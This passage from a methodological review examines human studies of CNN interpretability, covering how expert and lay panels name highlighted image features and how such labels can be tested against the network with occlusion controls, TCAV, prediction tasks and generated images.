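The first experiment had ten experts and no lay participants, and accuracy on artificial images fell as expertise rose. In the second experiment, accuracy on these images rose with expertise. Some subgroups contained only one person, so these opposite trends may reflect little more than individual differences. Computational neuroscientists and computer vision researchers performed about equally well, but those groups were small too.

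Lay participants also received simpler instructions, which described the images that most activated a feature map as the "favorite images" of a "computer program". They were paid €10 an hour, while experts received €15. The simpler wording was sensible, since lay people could hardly have followed the technical version, but it means that the groups differed in the explanation they received as well as in expertise. The simpler wording may even have helped the lay group. Giving everyone the simple version would avoid this problem.

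Borowski and colleagues conclude that future studies may be able to use larger lay panels instead of selected experts. This is reasonable for prediction but should be extended to naming with care. Participants found out after every trial whether they had been right, and lay participants in particular said this helped them learn new strategies. A naming study usually has no correct answer to show. The prediction task also required no words, so the study could not detect a difference in vocabulary, which is probably the most likely effect of expertise on names.

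### Studies in which background mattered

Larger and more sharply separated groups have shown clear differences, although with explanations in words and numbers instead of pictures. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots moved identically but explained themselves differently:

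- The first gave a reason for each action in ordinary language.
- The second only stated the action, such as "I will move right".
- The third displayed unlabelled numbers, which were its estimates of how good each possible action was.

Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence and understandability. Both groups liked the robot that gave reasons, and their rankings of it did not differ significantly. Compared with the AI students, the group without AI knowledge had about twice the odds of giving a higher ranking to the robot that stated its actions. The AI students had about twice the odds of giving a higher ranking to the robot with the numbers. They also considered that robot more intelligent than the one that stated its actions (p = 0.011), while the other group had no clear preference on intelligence.

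*Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), which discusses the same study, reports that both groups placed unwarranted faith in the numbers, but for different reasons. People with AI knowledge associated numbers with logical, algorithmic thinking, even when they could not fully understand them. People without it took the incomprehensible numbers as a sign that the robot must be intelligent.

The same thing could happen in a naming study. A neural network researcher might answer "eye" from experience with other classifiers, while a lay participant might give the same answer because eyes stand out in any face. Their votes would count as agreement. Ehsan and colleagues found the different reasons because participants had to explain every ranking in their own words. A naming form could ask "What made you choose this name?" for two or three of the sets, adding only a minute or so.

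Their screening is also a good model. Everyone took a knowledge test on computer science and AI, rated their own knowledge, and said whether they had ever taken an AI class. The researchers admitted only people who clearly belonged to one group or the other. They also checked that the groups had similar ages and education levels, and found no significant difference in either. That alone would be weak evidence that the groups were similar, but their average education levels were almost identical, at 5 and 4.95 on the same scale.

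The groups still differed in more than AI knowledge, because one came from a single university and the other from a paid crowdsourcing website. Crowd workers complete many online studies and may have learned to answer quickly. Excluding people with a little AI knowledge also makes the contrast between the groups sharper than it would be between the computer experts and lay participants in the 2023 study.

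Researchers can more easily separate knowledge of AI from knowledge of the subject if they measure both for every participant. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) did this in *Help Me Help the AI* with 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and sounds. They used a screening survey to choose people with every combination of AI and bird knowledge.

| | Low AI knowledge | Medium AI knowledge | High AI knowledge |
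|---|---|---|---|
| Low bird knowledge | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Medium bird knowledge | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| High bird knowledge | 2 | 3 | 2 |

In hour-long interviews, participants discussed how the app worked and looked at four kinds of mock explanations, including heatmaps. Nearly everyone was curious about the AI, but only some would have made an effort to learn more, mostly those who worked with AI or had an exceptional interest in birds. A study that measured only AI knowledge would have missed that an interest in birds could also motivate people to learn more. All the participants wanted practical information that would help them get better results from the app.

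Each cell had only one to three people, so these are observations from interviews, and Kim and colleagues do not present them as population estimates. The participants came partly from online groups for birdwatchers and for people who use AI in conservation, so they were probably more interested than the average user. But the grid would work well for a naming study. With 30 people for each combination of high or low AI knowledge and high or low subject knowledge, researchers could compare 60 people with 60 on each kind of expertise and see whether the two interact.

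The interviews also suggest that expertise might affect how people read a heatmap. One participant said that seeing the AI "looking at the right things" would increase their confidence. People who judge a heatmap this way compare it with the features they would use themselves. An experienced birdwatcher may use the eye-ring and wing bars, while a beginner may use the overall colour. Asking participants which part is highlighted before asking whether the network is right keeps the two judgements separate.

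### Culture and language

In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2024) reviewed 206 studies from 2012 to mid-2022 in which people judged explanations of AI decisions. Most of the studies had only Western participants and did not consider cultural differences, but drew conclusions about people in general. Most of the more than 30 literature reviews that Peters and Carman examined did not mention this problem either.

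They focus mainly on how people explain behaviour. In the psychological research they cite, participants from countries such as the United States tended to point to internal causes, such as beliefs and character, while participants from countries such as India, Korea and China more often mentioned social roles and circumstances. This difference has little direct bearing on how people name the highlighted part of an image. Two other findings in their survey are more relevant to naming. East Asian participants relied more than Western participants on similarity when they categorized objects, and they preferred more detailed explanations.

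If such differences carry over to highlighted pictures, panels in different countries might sort the same images into different groups. Some participants might group highlights that look alike, while others group those that fall on the same part of the body. A limit of one word per answer might also suit participants from some countries better than others. Peters and Carman say they know of no study that has tested whether people from these cultures respond differently to the corresponding kinds of AI explanations, and they warn against treating everyone from a country as alike.

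Peters and Carman point out that a panel from one country is acceptable if the conclusions are limited to that population. A study with 24 people from São Paulo can show how people like them name the pictures, but the abstract overgeneralizes if it refers to what "humans" see.

Panels from several countries create a different problem, because most of the experts can speak one language and most of the lay participants another. The 2023 article does not report how many of the computer experts and lay participants came from Brazil and how many from France. Suppose nine of the 11 computer experts were in France and ten of the 13 lay participants were in Brazil. A difference between the groups could then come from the French and Portuguese words for the parts of a face. Recruiting the same proportion of experts in each country prevents this, and a table showing the number of experts and lay participants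 from each country lets readers check the balance.

The instructions need to be translated as carefully as the list of labels. One translator can translate the form into the second language, and another can translate it back without seeing the original. If "lighter regions" comes back as "pale parts", participants in one country might have answered about fur colour instead of the highlighted regions.

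### What to report about the panel

Readers need enough detail to judge who the answers represent and whether a comparison between groups is fair. A report should include:

1. *Recruitment.* Where the researchers found each group, how many people they invited, how many finished, and what they paid them. "Eleven colleagues from two laboratories" and "eleven programmers from a recruitment site" are very different groups of computer experts.
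2. *Each kind of expertise, measured separately.* Four short questions are enough for a first screening: whether participants work in computing, whether they have trained a neural network, whether they have seen this kind of visualization before, and how well they know the pictured subject. A few test questions are better than self-ratings alone. For a study of birds, participants could name five common species without any highlighting.
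3. *Language and country.* The language of the form, each participant's first language, and the number of experts and lay participants in each country.
4. *Instructions.* The full wording, including any simplified version and who received it, and whether participants practised or got feedback.
5. *The planned comparison.* The main difference the researchers intended to test, the smallest difference that would matter, and the number of people needed to detect it or rule it out.
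6. *Results by group before pooling.* The votes of each group for every set of pictures, with a confidence interval for the difference. If the researchers then combine the groups, they should explain the weights.
7. *Individual answers.* The anonymous spreadsheet of answers should include each measure of expertise in its own column. In a small panel, a combination such as "ornithologist, France, aged 60 to 65" can identify someone, so broad categories are safer.

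## Testing whether the agreed label is true of the network

Even if 20 of 24 people call a highlighted region "eye", the network may be responding to something else. To find out, researchers have to test a prediction based on the label. If a group of filters responds to eyes, for example, hiding the eyes should weaken its response.

### Why a whole panel can be wrong

A panel may agree on "eye" simply because eyes stand out in almost any face. Showing people the same photographs without highlighting can reveal whether they would say "eye" anyway. People can also find the right part of the image but misidentify which of its properties the filter responds to. For example, a filter that responds to the yellow of the iris might respond just as strongly to a yellow button.

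Sometimes the visualization is misleading. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work in which networks with random weights produced saliency maps similar to those of a trained network. A panel might well find an eye in a map from a random network, even though that network has learned nothing.

Finally, a filter may respond because something is missing, which no highlight can show. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) found a ResNet-50 filter whose response increased with features of Border Collies and decreased with features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. Participants who saw only its strongest responses would name part of a collie and miss that the filter also depends on the absence of Leonberger features.

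Hesse and colleagues also trained a network on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it, and the network learned to rely on the patch. When they changed the training to discourage this, the patch's share of the heatmap fell from 40% to 8%, so a panel would probably have stopped mentioning it. But the network still used the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy. When the researchers added patches to photographs of malignant lesions, it recognized only 17% of them, compared with 88% without patches.

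### Hiding the eyes: a worked example

Suppose a panel has agreed on "eye" for a group of filters in cat photographs. The researchers can test the label in five steps:

1. Collect new photographs of cats with visible eyes, for instance 200 that neither the panel nor the visualization method has used.
2. Record the group's average response to each untouched photograph.
3. Hide both eyes and record the response again. Hiding only one may have little effect, because the other can still excite the filters.
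4. Restore the eyes and hide an equal area, in the same two shapes, elsewhere on the cat. Do this at ten random positions and average the responses.
5. Compare the two drops.

If R is the response to the untouched photograph, Rₑ the response without the eyes and R꜀ the average response with the other areas hidden, the effect specific to the eyes is:

(R − Rₑ)/R − (R − R꜀)/R = (R꜀ − Rₑ)/R

The invented numbers below show the calculation for four photographs.

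| Photograph | Untouched | Eyes hidden | Equal area hidden elsewhere | Drop without eyes | Drop in control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| B | 8.0 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| C | 12.0 | 9.0 | 9.6 | 25% | 20% | 5 points |
| D | 5.0 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 55% | 10% | 45 points |
| Average | | | | 42.5% | 12.5% | 30 points |

On average, hiding the eyes lowers the response by 30 percentage points more than hiding the same area elsewhere. Photograph C contributes almost nothing to this difference, so the researchers should look at what else in it activates the filters. Once they have results for all 200 photographs, they can resample them to get a confidence interval for the average difference. They should separately count photographs that show eyes but produce almost no response. These are evidence against the label, but the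 hiding test misses them because a response near zero can't fall much further.

The control matters because almost any change to a photograph can weaken a filter's response. Hesse and colleagues pasted small patches into a corner of the 100 photographs that excited each filter most. In VGG19, the average response was 2.98 without patches, 2.68 with random patches (a 10% drop), and 0.94 with patches chosen because they suppressed the filter (a 68% drop). Without the random patches, a researcher could have attributed the whole 68% drop to the content of the chosen patches.

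Hiding the muzzle as well helps to rule out a rival name.

| What weakens the response | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Hiding the eyes, but not the muzzle or other areas | The label "eye" fits |
| Hiding either the eyes or the muzzle | The filters respond to both parts or to the whole face, so "eye" is too narrow |
| Hiding the muzzle, but not the eyes | The panel named the wrong part |
| Hiding any area | The filters respond to something widespread, such as fur, or the patches disturb them |
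| Hiding none of these areas | The filters respond to the background, or to several features that can replace one another |

The result can depend on how the researchers hide the eyes. A black rectangle on a pale face adds sharp edges, which may excite or suppress a filter. Filling the area with its own average colour creates softer edges, and researchers can also replace the eyes with fur using an image-editing program. If two different fills give similar results, the effect probably comes from the missing eyes.

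Ms-IV finds its highlights by blacking out square patches, so blacking out the eyes in the same photographs to test the label would mostly repeat the calculation that produced the highlight. Using new photographs and a fill other than black makes the test more independent.

The researchers should then repeat the measurements with the network's "cat" score. The filters may respond strongly to eyes while the score hardly changes, because the ears and fur are enough for the network to recognize the cat. In that case, the researchers could report that these filters respond to eyes, but not that the network needs eyes to recognize cats. In the 2023 study, hiding the region that Ms-IV ranked highest rarely changed the predicted class.

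Some labels, such as "striped", name nothing that a patch can cover. For these, Kim and colleagues developed TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). The researchers collect photographs of striped things and random photographs, and train a simple classifier to separate the network's internal responses to the two sets. This gives a direction, *v*, that leads from "not striped" to "striped". For each photograph of a zebra, they calculate whether the "zebra" score would rise if the internal responses moved slightly in that direction:

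sensitivity = ∇*h* · *v*

Here ∇*h* measures how the class score changes with each internal response. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity. Even a meaningless set of photographs produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photographs and test whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" scored highly for zebras, but this test excluded it.

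### Predicting the network's output

People who understand what a network responds to should be able to predict its output for a new photograph. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 64 people who had technical backgrounds. The network was a version of VGG16 that recognized 20 kinds of object.

For each of 14 new photographs, participants saw 12 similar examples. In six of them, the network had correctly found a cat or horse; in three, it had missed one; and in the other three, it had reported one that was not there. Half the participants also saw saliency maps of the examples. All participants listed features they thought the network was sensitive to and predicted whether it would report the animal in the new photograph.

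The maps had a large effect on the features people named. With maps, 83.9% of these were things a map could highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6% without maps. Participants without maps more often mentioned general properties such as the background or colour. Predictions improved much less, from 55.1% to 60.7% correct (p = 0.045), which is less than one extra photograph out of 14. Measuring only the named features would have made the maps look like a clear success.

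Even 60.7% is below the 71% that somebody would have scored by always answering "yes", because the network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, six times correctly and four times wrongly. Participants did not know this proportion, but they also assumed too often that the network was right. Across all groups, they predicted 79.4% of its correct results, 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses.

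A more recent experiment in *VisionLogic* (2025) separates learning from testing. Participants first study photographs with explanations and the network's predictions, then predict the network's output for photographs without explanations. A control group sees no explanations, so the researchers can tell how much people learn from the photographs and predictions alone.

A sensible-looking explanation can also make people accept a wrong output. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each to compare four explanation methods. In one task, participants judged whether a prediction was correct after seeing its explanation. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. With Grad-CAM heatmaps of birds, they accepted 67.2% of wrong predictions, close to the 72.4% of correct ones they accepted.

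In a second task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes, without the class names, and tried to pick the correct one. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM explanations of bird images, participants chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network's prediction was right and 26.4% when it was wrong.

These participants did not name parts, but the results matter for naming studies. A panel could agree on the label "beak" for a bird that the network has misidentified, and the label would seem to explain a good decision. Researchers should include some photographs that the network gets wrong and report the labels for them separately. If those labels match the ones for the other photographs, they do not explain the errors.

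### Predicting the effect of hiding a part

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested participants' understanding of a feature map by having them predict its response instead of describing it. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated one feature map of Inception V1, alongside two copies of a separate photograph. Each copy had a square patch covering a different area, one where it weakened the feature map's response most and the other where it did so least. Participants were asked to choose the copy that would activate the feature map more strongly.

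The researchers assigned 50 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to each of five groups. Four groups saw different kinds of example images, and the fifth saw none. The researchers also calculated how well simple rules that used no knowledge of the feature map would do.

| Examples or rule | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Artificial images that activate the feature map | 67% |
| Photographs or other kinds of examples | 66% to 67% |
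| No examples | 60% |
| Rule: choose the copy that shows more of the main object | 63% |
| Rule: choose the copy whose patch covers the more uniform area | 63% |

The examples therefore put people only about four percentage points ahead of the best rules. Two researchers who had designed the task did just 1 to 6 points better than the crowd workers, so lack of effort doesn't explain the small advantage. People did much better at choosing between whole photographs in Borowski and colleagues' earlier task with the same network. The two tasks used different pictures and differed in difficulty, but recognizing the kind of photograph a filter prefers seems much easier than knowing which part of the photograph matters to the filter.

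Participants' choices agreed moderately, with Cohen's kappa, the version for two people, at most 0.40. The simple rule that best matched their choices was to keep visible the area people are more likely to look at, so some of their agreement may have come from shared attention. Zimmermann and colleagues also point out that the network may have learned to respond to the areas people find important, in which case shared attention would sometimes lead to the right answer.

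*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used this task with 191 online participants to evaluate MACO, a newer way of generating images that activate a filter. The task would also be easy to add to a naming study. After naming a set of pictures, participants could see two copies of a new photograph, one without the eyes and one without the muzzle. Those who answered "eye" should expect the network to respond more strongly to the copy with visible eyes. If it responds more strongly to the other copy, their label fails this test, even if most participants chose it.

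### Finding a planted bias

In the 2023 study, participants chose between a normal and a biased network, and they could succeed without knowing what the bias was. In a harder test, participants have to say what the network relies on, and the researchers already know the answer.

Kim and colleagues set up such a test in their 2017 paper. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption on each one. The captions always matched the photographs for the first network and were less reliable for the others. The researchers then tested the networks on photographs without captions. If a network still recognized the objects, it must have relied on the image. For cabs, all four networks relied mostly on the image, even the one whose captions were always right.

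Fifty Mechanical Turk workers looked at saliency maps from two of these networks and rated how important the image and the caption were. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. For cabs in the network with reliable captions, they rated the caption as more important, although the image was.

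Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, used computer-generated animals made of blocks. The two kinds, Peeky and Stretchy, differ in the position of their legs. In the training images, the animals' colour and block shape were also related to the class, but the background was not.

To find out what the network had learned, the researchers changed one attribute at a time. Changing the legs reversed 41.7% of its predictions, colour 7.1%, block shape 3.9% and background 2.6%. The rates for shape and background are close, but shape explained 31% of the variation in how the score changed, while background explained less than 1% because changing it pushed the score up or down at random. Colour explained 75% and the legs 93%. A test of the label "eye" should therefore record whether each change raises or lowers the score, which Ms-IV does not do.

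The researchers recruited 240 people, excluded those who had misunderstood the task, and analysed the answers of 192. One group saw 50 plain images sorted by the network's score. A second saw counterfactuals, which are images altered to raise or lower the score. The third saw images with highlighted concepts. Participants then said whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network.

| What participants saw | Correct overall | Legs | Colour | Background |
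|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain images sorted by score | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Highlighted concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

Counterfactuals did not significantly improve overall accuracy compared with the plain images (p = 0.44), though they helped people identify the role of the legs and colour. The group shown highlighted concepts scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and about 81% of them wrongly called the background relevant. Some complained that the highlights covered the whole animal, so they could not tell whether its colour, shape or position mattered.

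The block-animal study used concepts from an adapted version of Zhang and colleagues' method, whose best variant had done well in their matching task. People can evidently find a matching picture without knowing which attribute the network uses. However, the concepts in the block-animal study correlated only weakly with the network's output (0.21 to 0.34), so a better set might have helped more.

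A naming study with a planted bias would benefit from including a group that sees plain photographs sorted by the network's score. If this group finds the bias as often as people who see the highlights, the highlights did not help people find it.

### Testing labels with generated and edited images

Image generators now make it practical to test a label on pictures created after it was chosen. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, generate pictures from a label and measure how many activate the labelled neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary photographs do. For one neuron in ResNet-18, the most activating photographs suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat", so people looking at them could have agreed on either label. Only 26% of the pictures generated from the beard label passed the threshold, compared with 98% of those generated from the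 coat label.

For ResNet-50, pictures based on labels from six earlier automatic methods passed 45% to 58% of the time. Ji and colleagues report 86% for their own method after discarding labels that score below average on the same measure. Without that step, the result is 73%. Much of their gain over the best earlier method therefore comes from discarding low-scoring labels, and a naming study could do the same.

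Generated pictures can show that the named thing is enough to activate a neuron, but not that it is necessary. A picture of "cat eyes" will usually also contain a muzzle, so a neuron that detects muzzles might pass the test. Ji and colleagues also switched off a ResNet-50 neuron whose heatmaps mark cats' eyes, which mainly reduced accuracy for cats and related animals. The neuron clearly helps to recognize these animals, but switching off a muzzle neuron would probably have a similar effect. Hiding the eyes in a picture can distinguish a neuron that detects eyes from one that detects muzzles.

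Editing programs can do this with whole objects. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) removed the named object from photographs and left the rest of the scene in place. The responses of two neurons, labelled "volcano" and "steam train", dropped to almost zero. But the program sometimes failed to remove the object or left visible traces, so it was unclear whether the label or the edit was at fault. Researchers should therefore have someone who doesn't know the network's responses check the edited photographs, and should also make control edits that remove a different object.

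LINE finds its labels by trial and error. A language model suggests a name, an image generator draws it, and the neuron's response to the image determines whether the name is kept. The search starts with the names of 1,000 ImageNet classes, but for a quarter of the neurons the best label was not among them, which is further evidence that a fixed list may not contain the right answer.

The generated pictures activated the neurons more strongly than comparison images did about 95% of the time. Across ordinary photographs, however, the correlation between a neuron's response and an automatic rating of how well the label fitted was only about 0.05. Imprecision in the automatic rating lowers this correlation, but the gap suggests that a label can name something that activates a neuron and still explain little of the neuron's activity.

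Having people rate every photograph would be more reliable but too expensive. Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that testing a single label this way with three raters would cost about $600. They cut the number of ratings about 30-fold by mostly choosing photographs likely to affect the correlation, especially those that activated the neuron strongly and probably contained the named thing. They weighted the results to correct for this choice.

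Neuroscientists have begun to test descriptions in a similar way. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes neurons in the visual cortex of macaques using both the images that excite them most and those that suppress them most. The researchers then generate new images from each description and check how a computer model of the neurons responds to them. Naming studies could use both extremes too, which would help reveal filters that respond to the absence of a feature.

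Most of these tests concern machine-written labels, but they work just as well for labels from a panel. Researchers can now test every agreed label on new images after the vote, without recruiting anyone else.

### When agreement is a useful first test

It helps to check that people agree on a label before testing it on the network, because a label they disagree on is of little use to readers. If 24 people give 15 different names to a set of pictures, publishing one of them will confuse most readers, even if it happens to be right. Researchers also need an agreed name to know which part of the pictures to hide in the test.

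This argument holds best when the purpose is to explain a network in everyday words, and is weaker when a feature is real but has no everyday name. Most of the influential filters in Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' study matched no semantic part. An engineer who wants to know whether a network will fail on new photographs cannot ignore such filters just because they are hard to name.

Researchers can sometimes give a name to a feature that lacks one. In Sixt and colleagues' study, participants learned from a short video to use "Stretchy", a new term for an animal with its legs extended past its spine. Researchers could likewise invent a name for an unfamiliar feature, teach it with a few examples, and ask people to find the feature in new photographs. The study's participants all had academic degrees and had to pass comprehension tests, so a more varied panel might need more time to learn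 a new term.

Testing only the labels people agree on can also make a network seem better understood than it is. Suppose a study has 20 groups of filters, the panel agrees on names for eight, and six of those names pass the hiding test. The researchers could report that 75% of the agreed labels were correct, but they should also report that only 30% of all the groups have a label that passed.

The 12 groups without an agreed name also need testing, which doesn't require naming them. The researchers can switch off each group and measure how much the network's accuracy falls, or use Zimmermann and colleagues' task to see whether people can predict which hidden area matters. If switching off the unnamed groups lowers accuracy as much as switching off the named ones, the list of agreed names leaves out much of what the network relies on.
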